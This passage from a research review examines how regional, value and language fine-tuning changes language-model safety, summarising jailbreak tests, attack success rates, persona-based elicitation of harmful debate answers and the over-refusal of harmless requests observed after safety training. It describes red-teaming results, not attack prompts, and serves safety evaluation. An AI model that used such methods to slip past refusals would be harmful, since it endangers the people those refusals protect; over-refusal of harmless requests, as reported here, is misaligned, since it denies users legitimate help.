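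Quirks of the training text may explain some of the rest. People who appealed to power in their arguments often wrote that violence must be prevented, which could explain why models trained on power gave fewer violent answers. One debate connected with stimulation was about police entrapment, and both sides took a hard line on criminals. Different arguments for the same values might therefore have produced different risks.

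A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that the values themselves matter. Choi and colleagues told the models that prioritised a risky value to disregard it. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, an instruction to disregard self-direction lowered the score for answers about sexual content from 4.10 to 2.45, while an ordinary instruction to be safe lowered it only to 2.87. An instruction to disregard universalism lowered the scores for deception from 3.43 to 2.69 and for political campaigning from 3.50 to 2.65. The same instructions lowered the untuned model's scores by less than 0.4. However, the experiment did not test an instruction to disregard an unrelated value, so the instructions may have worked partly by hinting that the request was sensitive.

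### A model with no safety training to forget

Choi and colleagues started from what they call "vanilla" Llama-2 7B. Meta released Llama-2 both as a raw pretrained model and as a safety-trained chat model. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta tells developers to add safety measures before deploying the raw model.

Choi's model was almost certainly not the chat version. Before any value training, it received the worst possible harmfulness score on 65% of requests for sexual content, 51% of those about political campaigning and 40% of those about deception. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the chat model's rate across the whole collection was 0.3%. Because Choi's model refused almost no requests before value training, the study can't show safety forgetting. At most, it shows that values can bring risks of their own.

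Even that holds only for some kinds of harm. In the three categories of the follow-up experiment, the value-trained models were slightly less harmful on average than the untuned one, scoring 4.10 against 4.31 for sexual content, 3.43 against 3.51 for deception and 3.50 against 3.94 for political campaigning. The experiment used the categories most strongly linked to a value and the models that held that value most strongly, so if value training made models more likely to fulfil harmful requests, the effect should have been easiest to see there.

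### Values that increased refusals

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) worked with 15 everyday values, including empathy, creativity, privacy and, for comparison, violence and deception. They started from four public collections of preference pairs and had a language model list the values in each answer. For each value, they kept the pairs in which exactly one answer expressed it and marked that answer as preferred, even if the original annotators had rejected it. This reversed the annotators' preference in 53% of the pairs for empathy and 64% of those for violence.

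They then trained LoRA adapters with DPO on eight models, three only pretrained and five already trained as assistants. They measured safety with AdvBench, a collection of 500 harmful instructions. Refusals rose after training on empathy, honesty, legality and privacy, and fell after training on violence and deception. The largest fall came from training on creativity, a value that seems harmless.

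These results come from models that had both the training and a system prompt telling them to express the value, and the prompt probably caused much of the effect. In essays and other texts on political topics, Llama-3.1-Instruct expressed the target value 2.8% of the time before training and 4.3% after. With only the prompt it reached 16.2%, and with both, 21.5%. The other assistant models showed the same pattern, while the raw models did not follow the prompt unless they had also been trained. Because Arora and colleagues average the refusals over all eight models, it is hard to tell how much the training itself changed the refusals of a safety-trained model.

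Training a model on one value also made it express related values. Models trained on creativity talked about innovation, and those trained on justice talked about fairness. Assistant models trained on deception mostly expressed transparency and accountability, presumably because 1,780 pairs in favour of lying were not enough to override their earlier safety training. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) proposes a way to measure such side effects across a whole system of values. A team that trains a model to respect tradition more, for example, should expect its other values to change as well.

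Training on each of the 15 values made the models more empathetic and more likely to validate what the user had said. A refusal test would not detect this change, even though a chatbot that agrees too readily can do harm without breaking a rule.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. Choi and colleagues found their clearest increase in harm when models completed sentences, while Arora and colleagues counted refusals of harmful requests. In the three categories where Choi and colleagues report scores for both sentence completion and harmful requests, they also found no increase in harm when models responded to harmful requests.

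Tests of toxicity and tests of compliance with harmful requests can give opposite results. Training on Alpaca cut the toxicity probability of Choi's model by more than two thirds, but in Qi and colleagues' experiments the same data made Llama-2's chat model comply with many more harmful requests. The starting models differed, so this isn't a clean comparison. But a developer who saw only the toxicity score would have concluded that training on Alpaca made the model much safer.

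The training data probably explain part of the difference too. Two of Arora's four collections, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, contain harmful requests with safer and less safe answers. An answer that expresses legality will often be a refusal or a warning, so training a model to prefer such answers may teach it to refuse. Choi's training data, which consist of arguments about social issues, don't teach refusal in this way.

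Reversed pairs could have the opposite effect, by rewarding a harmful answer that annotators had rejected. However, the number of reversals doesn't predict the results. Arora and colleagues reversed 49% of the pairs for creativity and 55% of those for honesty, yet training on creativity weakened refusals most and training on honesty strengthened them. The content of the pairs must matter more. Repeating the training without the two safety collections would show how much of the increase in refusals came from the values.

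Differences between the starting models explain less of the gap. Safety training reduces toxic text, but not by enough to account for it. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) reports rates of 9.3% for the base Llama-2 7B and 6.3% for the chat version. Three of Arora's models were also base models. The starting model mainly limits what each study can show, because a study can only measure a loss of refusals in a model that refused before fine-tuning.

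The choice between supervised and preference training isn't a good explanation either. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, trained the same models on the same data with six methods, then attacked them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. After training on legal reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average attack success rate of 12.3% with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. After training on maths problems, the rate was 8.5% with supervised fine-tuning and 9.1% with DPO. Longer training made the model more vulnerable with both methods, even though the rejected answers for DPO included unsafe ones. None of this data was about values, but using DPO evidently isn't enough by itself to protect refusals.

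The remaining difference is Arora's system prompt, which had no equivalent in Choi's main tests. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), researchers used prompts alone to steer models towards or against various values, and the models refused more often when the prompt asked for strong opposition to a value. Telling a model to express legality would very likely affect whether it helps with a burglary. The part of the effect that comes from the prompt would disappear without it, so it has little bearing on what happens to the weights.

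### Voicing a view without causing harm

Refusing to help build bombs is a fairly easy case for a regional model, because almost every government agrees about it. It is harder to voice a view that many people in a country hold without insulting those who disagree. *When Personas Become Harmful* (Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a religious traditionalist arguing against same-sex marriage, and treats the position as legitimate but language that demeans gay people as harm.

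Shen and colleagues collected controversial topics from debate websites and from news in eight countries, including Egypt, India and Brazil. Each topic came with a persona, a short description of someone with strong values, which the model had to adopt. GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrote topics and personas to make GPT-4o-mini produce something harmful, and succeeded for 47% of the debate topics and 55% of the news stories. The researchers judged harm using UNESCO's principles of global citizenship, such as human rights and respect for diversity.

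They then had a model revise the harmful answers to fit the principles, and trained five open models on the revised answers. The table shows the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Harmfulness | Faithfulness to the persona |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Persona, no extra training | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Persona, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.25 | 0.67 |
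| Persona, after DPO as well | 0.18 | 0.56 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed more than half of the harm and lowered the model's faithfulness by 0.12. Adding DPO lowered faithfulness by almost as much again but removed far less harm. So a developer can probably make a model much less offensive with a modest loss of faithfulness to the values it is meant to express, but further reductions in harm come with a proportionally larger loss. In a variant of the method, the user can set safety and faithfulness separately, although the safety setting had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

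The same principles guided the revision of the training answers and the judging, which favours the trained models. The principles also affect which values look dangerous. Personas that started from the value of power led to harm in 72% of cases, those from tradition in 60% and those from universalism in 38%. A judge who looks for respect for diversity will find universalists less objectionable than traditionalists. GPT-4.1 had also made many of the personas extreme (one commands a paramilitary group), so the 60% figure is weak evidence about ordinary religious people. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that critics may see the principles as liberal and democratic, but point out that UNESCO's 194 member states have recognised them.

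### Training on survey answers

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) used the method closest to a low-compute regional fine-tune. They wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values and asked three models with seven or eight billion parameters to rate each statement from 1 to 6. To weaken a value, they changed its ratings to 1, kept the model's own ratings for the other nine, and trained a LoRA adapter on the resulting ratings. On new statements, ratings for the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings for the other values moved by less than 0.6.

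To find out whether this changed more than the models' answers to questionnaires, Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, the writer has refused to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. Someone who cares a lot about security would side with the writer, and someone who doesn't would side with the friend. For each post, the researchers calculated

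gain = Σᵢ wᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ),

where q and p are the probabilities of each verdict before and after the value was weakened. The weight w is 1 for the verdict that should become more likely, −1 for the opposite verdict and 0.5 for the remaining one. Suppose the model at first gives 60% to "not in the wrong", 30% to "in the wrong" and 10% to a neutral verdict. If weakening security changes these to 50%, 40% and 10%, the gain is 0.10 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.20, or 20%.

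The average gains were 18.5% for Qwen3 8B, 10.6% for Llama-3.1 8B and 5.1% for Falcon3 7B. So training on survey ratings alone affected how the models judged everyday conflicts, though Qwen's gain is equivalent to moving only about nine percentage points from one verdict to its opposite. DPO on the same statements had almost no effect or moved verdicts in the wrong direction.

Conformity was the exception. The ratings fell as planned, but verdicts in all three models moved slightly in the wrong direction. Most of the conformity statements were about following rules and showing restraint. When Nie and colleagues rewrote them to describe actions, the gain became positive in every model. Rewriting the statements for three other values in the opposite way weakened their effects.

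Nie and colleagues didn't test refusals, but they had the models play text adventures that record unethical behaviour. Weakening the value placed on achievement reduced violations in all three models. Weakening the value placed on power reduced them in two models but increased them in Llama, so weakening a value that sounds dangerous doesn't reliably make a model safer.

### From personal profiles to national ones

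A regional team can't predict the risks of a fine-tune from its country's value profile. If the country rates tradition highly, Choi's correlations give no particular cause for concern, but tradition is the second most dangerous value in Shen's figures. Universalism looks comparatively safe in Shen's study but correlates with deception in Choi's. The rankings depend on the training text, the test and the definition of harm, all of which would differ again in a real project.

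National profiles are also much flatter than the ones Choi and colleagues used, because they average the ratings of people who disagree. If half a country rates tradition 6 and the other half rates it 2, the average is 4. A moderate profile like this could well have smaller effects than an extreme one, but these experiments don't measure them.

A team can control how it writes its data more easily than what its compatriots believe. Nie's results suggest that statements about what people do will carry over to a model's advice better than statements about rules. Arora's results suggest that the data should include examples in which acting on a value means refusing a request. For instance, an Emirati data set about hospitality could include a host who politely declines to help a guest forge a visa.

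Before release, the team would need to run separate tests for harmful requests, toxic language and advice on contentious subjects, since a good result on one is weak evidence of good results on the others. For contentious subjects, it would also have to decide in advance whose definition of harm to use. UNESCO's principles are one option, but a government that commissioned a model to reflect its own values may not accept them.

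Nearly all of this evidence is in English. Choi and Arora trained and tested only in English, Shen translated the foreign news into English, and Nie took the personal conflicts from Reddit. Training a model on Estonian values with Estonian text changes both its language and its values, and the change of language alone may affect refusals.

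## What adapting a model to a language or country does to its safety

Researchers can separate the effect of language from the effect of values by teaching a model the same harmless material in several languages and comparing the results. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) did this with nine languages in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They had Google's Gemini write 1,000 English requests with answers, modelled on the Dolly dataset, and checked that none concerned anything dangerous. Gemini then translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. Because the content stayed the same, any differences between the resulting models should come mainly from the language.

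One experiment used LoRA to train two assistant models from each of three families, Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3. The models had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The main runs made one pass through the data, with three seeds per language, and longer runs and other variations brought the total to 357 models. Each model was then tested on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics, in English and in the language it was trained on. Because no model was tested in any other language (Danish-trained models weren't tested in Greek, for example), a team with users in several countries can't use the results to judge how training in one country's language affects refusals in the others.

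### Tuning language and test language

The table gives the ASR for the smallest model in each family, for the three tuning languages with published figures.

| Model | Tuning language | English test, before | English test, after | Test in tuning language, before | Test in tuning language, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
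| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% | 38.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% | 69.8% | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

Training Llama in English barely changed its English refusals, but training it on the same material in Portuguese or Hindi raised its English attack success rate (ASR) by 15 or 16 points. The Hindi-trained model became more compliant when tested in English but less compliant when tested in Hindi.

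These runs used a strong LoRA setting, which multiplied the adapter's update by 8. When Hawkins and colleagues reduced the multiplier to 2, the Portuguese version of Gemma rose only from 30.2% to 36.8% in English, but from 17.7% to 42.5% in Portuguese. A developer who tested it only in English might well have attributed the change to noise.

The steepest relative rise was in a larger model, Gemma-3-4B, which complied with about four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after training in Portuguese as it had before. Its compliance with harmful requests in English hardly changed after English training and generally fell after training in other languages, so testing only in English would have suggested that adaptation had made the model slightly safer.

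In two thirds of cases, attack success rate (ASR) grew by a larger factor in the tuning language than it did for an English-trained model tested in English. These larger factors partly reflect low starting points, because most of the models complied less often in other languages than in English before tuning. Portuguese training almost doubled Llama's ASR in Portuguese, from 13.2% to 25.8%, but raised it by more percentage points in English. The finding is weaker than it sounds if the model started low because it wrote Portuguese too poorly to give a usable harmful answer.

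Models may need a decent command of a language before training can make them dangerous in it, and there is some evidence for this. In the smallest Gemma and Llama models, the attack success rate in the tuning language tended to grow more for languages with a larger presence online (rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.84). The correlations for English tests were weaker and not statistically significant. But the measurements are also least reliable for the smaller languages. A model translated the answers back into English for the judge, and reviewers found its translations accurate at least 91% of the time for six languages but only 74% of the time for Irish and Tagalog. In the Irish training data, 17% of the sampled examples were also mistranslated.

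In a smaller experiment with models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, at the gentler setting, Qwen models again became less compliant and Llama more compliant in English. But this time, English training raised Llama's English ASR more than Hindi training did. The claim that other languages amplify the damage may therefore not hold for the larger models that a government would probably use.

### Capability tests miss the change

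As with Guo and colleagues' LoRA run on Llama, an ordinary knowledge test would not have revealed the problem. Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent relationship between harmful compliance and scores on TinyMMLU, a shortened version of MMLU. In the smallest Gemma, higher scores went with more harmful compliance. In the smallest Llama, compliance rose while scores fell. In the larger Gemma and both Qwen models, compliance mostly fell while scores held steady or improved.

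A fall in compliance with harmful requests can also mean that a model has stopped working. Qwen3-0.6B's compliance in Hindi fell from 42.3% to 4.8%, but the model also began to answer fewer ordinary requests. After five passes through the data, the attack success rate often dropped to zero, which Hawkins and colleagues attribute to the models' collapse rather than to improved safety.

Adapting a model to a profession gives similarly uneven results. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) covers 216 combinations of model, field and training method. On average, the attack success rate of safety-trained models rose by only 3.3 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, one Gemma model lost 10–13% after training on healthcare or finance, while a Llama model improved after training on law or finance. The paper recommends measuring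 trustworthiness again after every adaptation, which would be sound advice for languages too. But research on fine-tuning often omits languages other than English. For example, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports only English tests and leaves other languages to future work.

### Too much compliance or too much refusal

Why would the same lessons make Llama more compliant and the larger Gemma less so? Hawkins and colleagues looked for an answer in the models' internal states. They gave each model 44 harmful and 44 ordinary requests, recorded its state h at the last token of each, and calculated

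v = mean(h for harmful requests) − mean(h for ordinary requests).

The vector v describes how the model separates the two kinds of request. Training changes v by Δv = v_after − v_before, and the length of Δv shows how far the separation has moved.

In both Llama models, the smallest shifts in v coincided with the largest rises in English ASR. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, the smallest shifts coincided with more refusals, and larger ones brought the models back towards their original behaviour. English training usually moved v furthest, but often left compliance close to its original level. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that a small shift leaves a model uncertain about a request, and that each model family then falls back on its own default, with Llama answering and the larger Gemma and Qwen models refusing.

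This is a plausible account of a pattern across nine languages, but Hawkins and colleagues didn't test it by moving v directly. The requests were also in English, so it is not surprising that English training moved the states furthest. They call the increase in refusals exaggerated, but they measured refusals of harmful requests and not over-refusal, so some of these models may have become safer in English.

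### National models already in use

Governments and companies have released many models adapted to a country. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, compared ten models in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. They call models "sovereign" if domestic institutions develop them with local data as national alternatives to mostly English-centred models. They collected questions from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams, and asked 15 native speakers to rate longer answers. To test safety, they wrapped each of ten harmful requests in 75 jailbreak prompts.

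Two of the models, Thailand's Typhoon and AI Sweden's Nordic-Llama3, derive from Meta's Llama3-8B, so they can be compared with their ancestor.

| Model | Thai questions correct | Norwegian questions correct | ASR with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 47.1% | 62.4% | 15.6% |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8% | 61.4% | 34.0% |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B | 22.5% | 61.4% | 70.8% |
| Ministral-8B (France) | 35.2% | 53.5% | 73.6% |

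Neither adapted model knew more about its own region than the original did. GPT-4o, made by an American company, scored 72.7% on the Thai questions and 95.0% on the Norwegian ones. Both adapted models were also much easier to jailbreak than the original. Even without a jailbreak, Nordic-Llama3 gave harmful answers to five of the ten requests, while Llama3-8B gave none.

Typhoon's one clear benefit was more fluent Thai. Native speakers scored its fluency at 3.0 out of 5, against 1.0 for Llama3-8B, though they rated its cultural fit slightly lower. In Norwegian, Nordic-Llama3 scored below the model it derives from on both fluency and cultural fit, although testing a Swedish organisation's model only in Norwegian may be a little unfair. With so few raters across six languages, small gaps in these scores mean little.

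### What a comparison of released models can show

The jump from 15.6% to 70.8% may not be safety forgetting. Chae and colleagues suggest that local fine-tuning increased the risk, but they don't establish whether the Thai and Swedish developers started from Meta's safety-trained assistant or, like Choi and colleagues, from a raw model with no safety training to lose. Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for either model. Ministral, which Mistral developed itself, did even worse than Nordic-Llama3, so a model can be this easy to jailbreak without being adapted from Llama.

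A Thai ministry choosing between Typhoon and Llama3-8B needs to know which model is riskier today, whatever the cause. It can learn this directly from a comparison of the released models, at least for these ten requests and one method of attack. A developer deciding whether to fine-tune needs a before-and-after experiment like Hawkins's, where the starting weights are known and only the training changes. But 1,000 translated examples do not represent the much larger training runs behind a national model well. The best evidence would come from a national project that saved its weights after each stage of training and ran the same safety tests on all of them.

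Other comparisons show that calling a model "regional" predicts little about its safety. *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on harmful requests in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three local languages. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for seven of the models. A dash marks an untested combination.

| Model | Formal Indonesian | Colloquial Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese |
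|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor2-8B (regional) | 40.2% | 32.8% | 39.2% | 35.6% |
| Sahabat-AI (Indonesian) | 13.6% | 19.8% | 26.6% | 34.8% |
| SEA-LION-v3 (regional) | 11.0% | 14.0% | 25.0% | 25.8% |
| SeaLLMs-v3-7B (regional) | 7.2% | 9.2% | 14.0% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 19.8% | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4% | 4.8% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 11.6% |

In formal Indonesian, the four regional models gave unsafe answers at rates from 7.2% to 40.2%, and the general-purpose models fell within or below that range. Sahabat-AI gave about three times as many unsafe answers as Gemma 2, the model family named in its file name. SEA-LION looks safer than Llama but less safe than Gemma. It isn't clear which is the right comparison, because the paper lists SEA-LION once as a nine-billion-parameter model and once as an eight-billion-parameter Llama derivative.

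Azmi and colleagues also define "unsafe" more broadly than most tests do. Their definition includes answers that treat the supernatural as proven science, support a region's separation from Indonesia, or misuse Pancasila, the state ideology, to justify harm. A foreign model could fail some of these questions without having lost any of its safety training. GPT-4o judged all the answers, including its own.

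In *Qorǵau*, Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues (2025) found that KazLLM, a model built for Kazakhstan, was less safe than Llama on Kazakh questions at 8 billion parameters but not at 70 billion. The smaller KazLLM gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of Kazakh questions, against 14.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, while both larger models gave unsafe answers to about 12%. In English, the smaller KazLLM gave unsafe answers to only 5.5% of questions.

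### Local subjects and mixed languages

Many unsafe answers come from questions about local subjects. In the Russian half of Qorǵau, questions specific to Kazakhstan or Russia make up 38% of the set but accounted for 85% of Llama-3.1-70B's unsafe answers. Disputed history and politics were the hardest topics.

People in Kazakhstan often mix Kazakh and Russian in one sentence, so Goloburda and colleagues wrote each of 500 questions in Kazakh, in Russian and in a mix of the two. Llama-3.1-70B gave 50 unsafe answers in Kazakh, 34 in Russian and 86 on the mixed questions, so testing each language separately would have missed its worst result. YandexGPT, a Russian model, was safer on the mixed questions than on those in either language alone.

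English is not reliably the safest language. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated 200 harmful requests into 59 other languages. The attack success rate for Olmo-3.1-32B, an American open model, was zero in English and averaged 13.7% in translation. Llama-3.3-70B's rate was higher in English, at 13.0% compared with 5.3% in translation.

They also replaced generic terms in the translated requests with local groups, institutions or events. When the rest of the wording stayed fixed, this did not change the attacks' overall success rate, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours that succeeded with at least one version succeeded with both. Testers therefore need both kinds of request.

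### Adding safety data in local languages

Azmi and colleagues tried to make Sailor2, the least safe model in their comparison, safer. They took 2,014 harmful requests in formal Indonesian, had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each, and trained Sailor2 on the resulting pairs for one pass with LoRA. Out of 500 test requests in each language variety, unsafe answers fell from 201 to 35 in formal Indonesian and from 164 to 29 in colloquial Indonesian. They also fell from 196 to 45 in Javanese and from 178 to 45 in Sundanese, although the training data contained neither language. Scores on six Indonesian knowledge and reasoning tests changed by less than one point.

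The improvement is large, but the test was favourable. The training and test requests came from the same collection, and a language model had written many of the Indonesia-specific ones by imitating a few hundred originals. GPT-4o both wrote the model answers and judged the results. The most serious gap is that Azmi and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal. All the training requests were harmful, so Sailor2 may also have learned to refuse innocent questions about Javanese ritual.

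Neuwinger and colleagues designed their training data to avoid this problem. They removed the words that make a request harmful, leaving a template such as "Where can I buy ___ without a prescription?" A model could translate the template without refusing because nothing in it is dangerous. The model then filled the gap with a drug in one version and cough sweets in another, so each harmful request had a harmless counterpart. They produced training data in 44 languages from 2,000 English requests.

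They fine-tuned four assistant models on refusals, harmless answers and general instructions, then trained the resulting models with DPO on their own answers. The table shows the results on a separate set of requests in up to 60 languages.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after DPO | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after fine-tuning | Over-refusal after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
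| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |

The two versions of Apertus, a Swiss multilingual model, improved on both measures. Olmo became much harder to misuse but refused one harmless request in five. Llama seems to have become safer with almost no downside, but its refusals rose from 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench, another over-refusal test. The researchers estimate that about a fifth of the requests in OR-Bench are harmful and deserve a refusal, so the true increase in over-refusal is probably smaller. All four models also lost between 7 and 16 points on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems.

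Some of the over-refusal in the table may not be an error either. When native or fluent speakers reviewed a sample of the data, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. This disagreement hardly affects comparing each model with its earlier version, but it makes the absolute rates unreliable.

The improvement in attack success rate carried over almost fully to languages outside the training data, as it did in Indonesia. A team in a small country might therefore not need thousands of safety examples in its own language. It would still need to test the model in that language, because Hawkins's results show that harm doesn't spread between languages so predictably.

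Both experiments show that developers can add multilingual safety to a finished assistant. Neither started from a model known to have lost its refusals through regional training, so they don't directly show that developers can restore what such training removes. Mixing safety examples into the training doesn't always help, and in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* it raised the attack success rate by about 10 points on average. Developers can also merge safety into a model's weights, as researchers have tried with Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu models, or have a separate local guard model check requests and answers.

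### Ukrainian and Russian versions of one model

Refusal tests don't measure which side a model takes in a political dispute. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested whether, as many people would expect, a model adapted to Ukrainian favours Ukraine's account of the war and one adapted to Russian favours Russia's. It used Google's Gemma 3 12B and three models derived from it: Lapa and MamayLM, both made for Ukrainian, and Saiga, made for Russian.

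Kamińska and Klynina chose ten disputed narratives, including the claims that Ukrainians and Russians are one people, that the United States organised the Euromaidan protests as a coup, and that Ukraine has a Nazi regime. For each narrative, a model had to weigh the factual position against the Russian state's by dividing 100% between them. One version of the prompt asked for a structured analysis, and the other was short and conversational. They gave the models both versions in English, Ukrainian and Russian.

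With the analytical prompt in Russian, Saiga gave the factual position 78% on average, MamayLM 77.5%, the original Gemma 70% and Lapa 50.5%. On the claim about a Nazi regime, Saiga gave it 95% and Lapa 30%. Saiga and Lapa listed much the same facts, such as the poor election results of Ukraine's far right, but Saiga labelled the Russian claims as propaganda while Lapa presented them as respectable historical arguments.

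With the analytical prompt, Lapa's average was below the mean of the four models in English (by 9.5 points) and Ukrainian (by 12) as well as in Russian (by 18.5). Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa's training data contained mostly literature and everyday language, while Saiga's included Russian writing that rebuts these claims. They did not inspect either data set, so this is a guess.

The gap between the two Ukrainian models is the best evidence against predicting a model's values from its target language. Lapa and MamayLM share a base model and a target language, yet they scored 27 points apart in Russian, with MamayLM almost level with the Russian model. The developers' choices of data and training method must have mattered more than the target language. The audit can't separate the effects of those choices, because it compares finished models from different teams.

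The scores also depend heavily on the form of the question. When Gemma was asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, it wrote that the evidence that they are was significantly stronger, but then gave that view 35%. With the conversational prompt, it gave 75%. MamayLM's lead over the average in Russian disappeared with the conversational prompt. Each model gave the same percentages in all five repeats, but only because the settings removed the usual randomness from its answers. The repeats therefore don't show how much a small change of wording would matter.

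Adaptation made little difference on some subjects. With the analytical prompt in Russian, all four models gave the factual position on Crimea exactly 75% of the time, and even Lapa did so at least 60% of the time on the killings in Bucha. Kamińska and Klynina think that extensive legal and forensic records in the original training data kept these answers stable. If they are right, a regional team should focus its political tests on subjects where such records are thin. A Ukrainian agency would also need to run those tests in Russian, because many Ukrainians speak it.

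## Several fine-tunes in a row, and how to keep safety through them

An organisation that adapts a regional model for its own purposes adds another round of training, as the makers of Sahabat-AI did when they built on SEA-LION. Rounds also accumulate over time. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how developers keep language models up to date, gives changing regulations and cultural norms as reasons to align a model again after release. If a government revised its rules on online speech every two years, the same chatbot could go through five rounds in a decade.

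No published experiment seems to have applied two or more regional value fine-tunes in a row and measured refusals after each one. Several teams have trained models on a series of ordinary tasks, such as medicine and code, and their results show how damage to refusals builds up and whether the order of training matters. Another team trained a model on two sets of preferences in turn, which is closer to regional training in method but didn't involve any country's values. These studies can show what repeated training is capable of doing to refusals and which protections hold up, but they can't be used to predict how much harm a particular pair of regional fine-tunes would do.

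### Three tasks in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two finished assistants, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on three harmless tasks: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples and its own LoRA adapter. After each task they merged the adapter into the weights, so the next task started from the changed model, and tested the merged model on 240 harmful requests. The tasks came from TRACE, a benchmark for training models on one task after another. Its creators had already found that such training weakens safety, as *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) recounts.

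The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after each round of training for all six orders of the three tasks. Before any of this training, ASR was 52.1% for Mistral and 5.8% for Llama.

| Order | Mistral, round 1 | Mistral, round 2 | Mistral, round 3 | Llama, round 1 | Llama, round 2 | Llama, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, German, science | 59.2% | 72.5% | 76.2% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
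| Science, German, code | 65.4% | 72.9% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
| German, code, science | 68.3% | 66.2% | 74.6% | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, German | 59.2% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| German, science, code | 68.3% | 75.8% | 67.1% | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
| Science, code, German | 65.4% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |

Every sequence left the model less safe than the original. On average, ASR rose to 68.7% for Mistral and 33.5% for Llama. Mistral already complied with half of the requests at the start, so its ASR had less room to rise than Llama's. The ASR of Google's Gemma-2-9B rose much less, from 2.1% to an average of 8.5% over the same six orders.

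On Llama, ASR after the science round was 10.4% when that round came first and averaged 47.7% when it came last. Part of that gap arose because the other two tasks had already raised ASR. The science round alone added 4.6 points when it came first and 12.9 or 21.7 points when it came last. The same 5,000 examples therefore raised ASR roughly three to five times as much in a model that had already been through two rounds.

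Code had the opposite pattern. It raised Llama's ASR by 24.6 points when it was the first task, more than either of the other tasks did, but lowered ASR by 2.5 and 14.2 points in the two sequences where it was last. On Mistral, code lowered ASR whenever it followed another task, in one case from 72.9% to 57.9%.

A lower ASR doesn't prove that refusals came back. After a round of training only on code, a model may write harmful answers too clumsily for the judge to count them as successful attacks. The unprotected Mistral models also refused only about 4% of harmless requests that sound sensitive, compared with 13.0% before training, so their general caution had not returned.

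The differences between orders are too large to be random variation. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one sequence with three seeds, the standard deviation of the final ASR was 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama. Across orders, the final ASR varied by 18 points for Mistral and more than 30 for Llama.

Successive fine-tunes can weaken safety even when the task stays the same. Three rounds of code, with about 1,667 examples each, raised ASR by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama. The increase for Llama is close to that from a single round of 5,000 examples, but for Mistral it is more than twice as large. A team that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on similar regional material therefore can't assume that smaller rounds are safer. It should also test safety in its own language, because these tests were only in English.

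### Why the order matters

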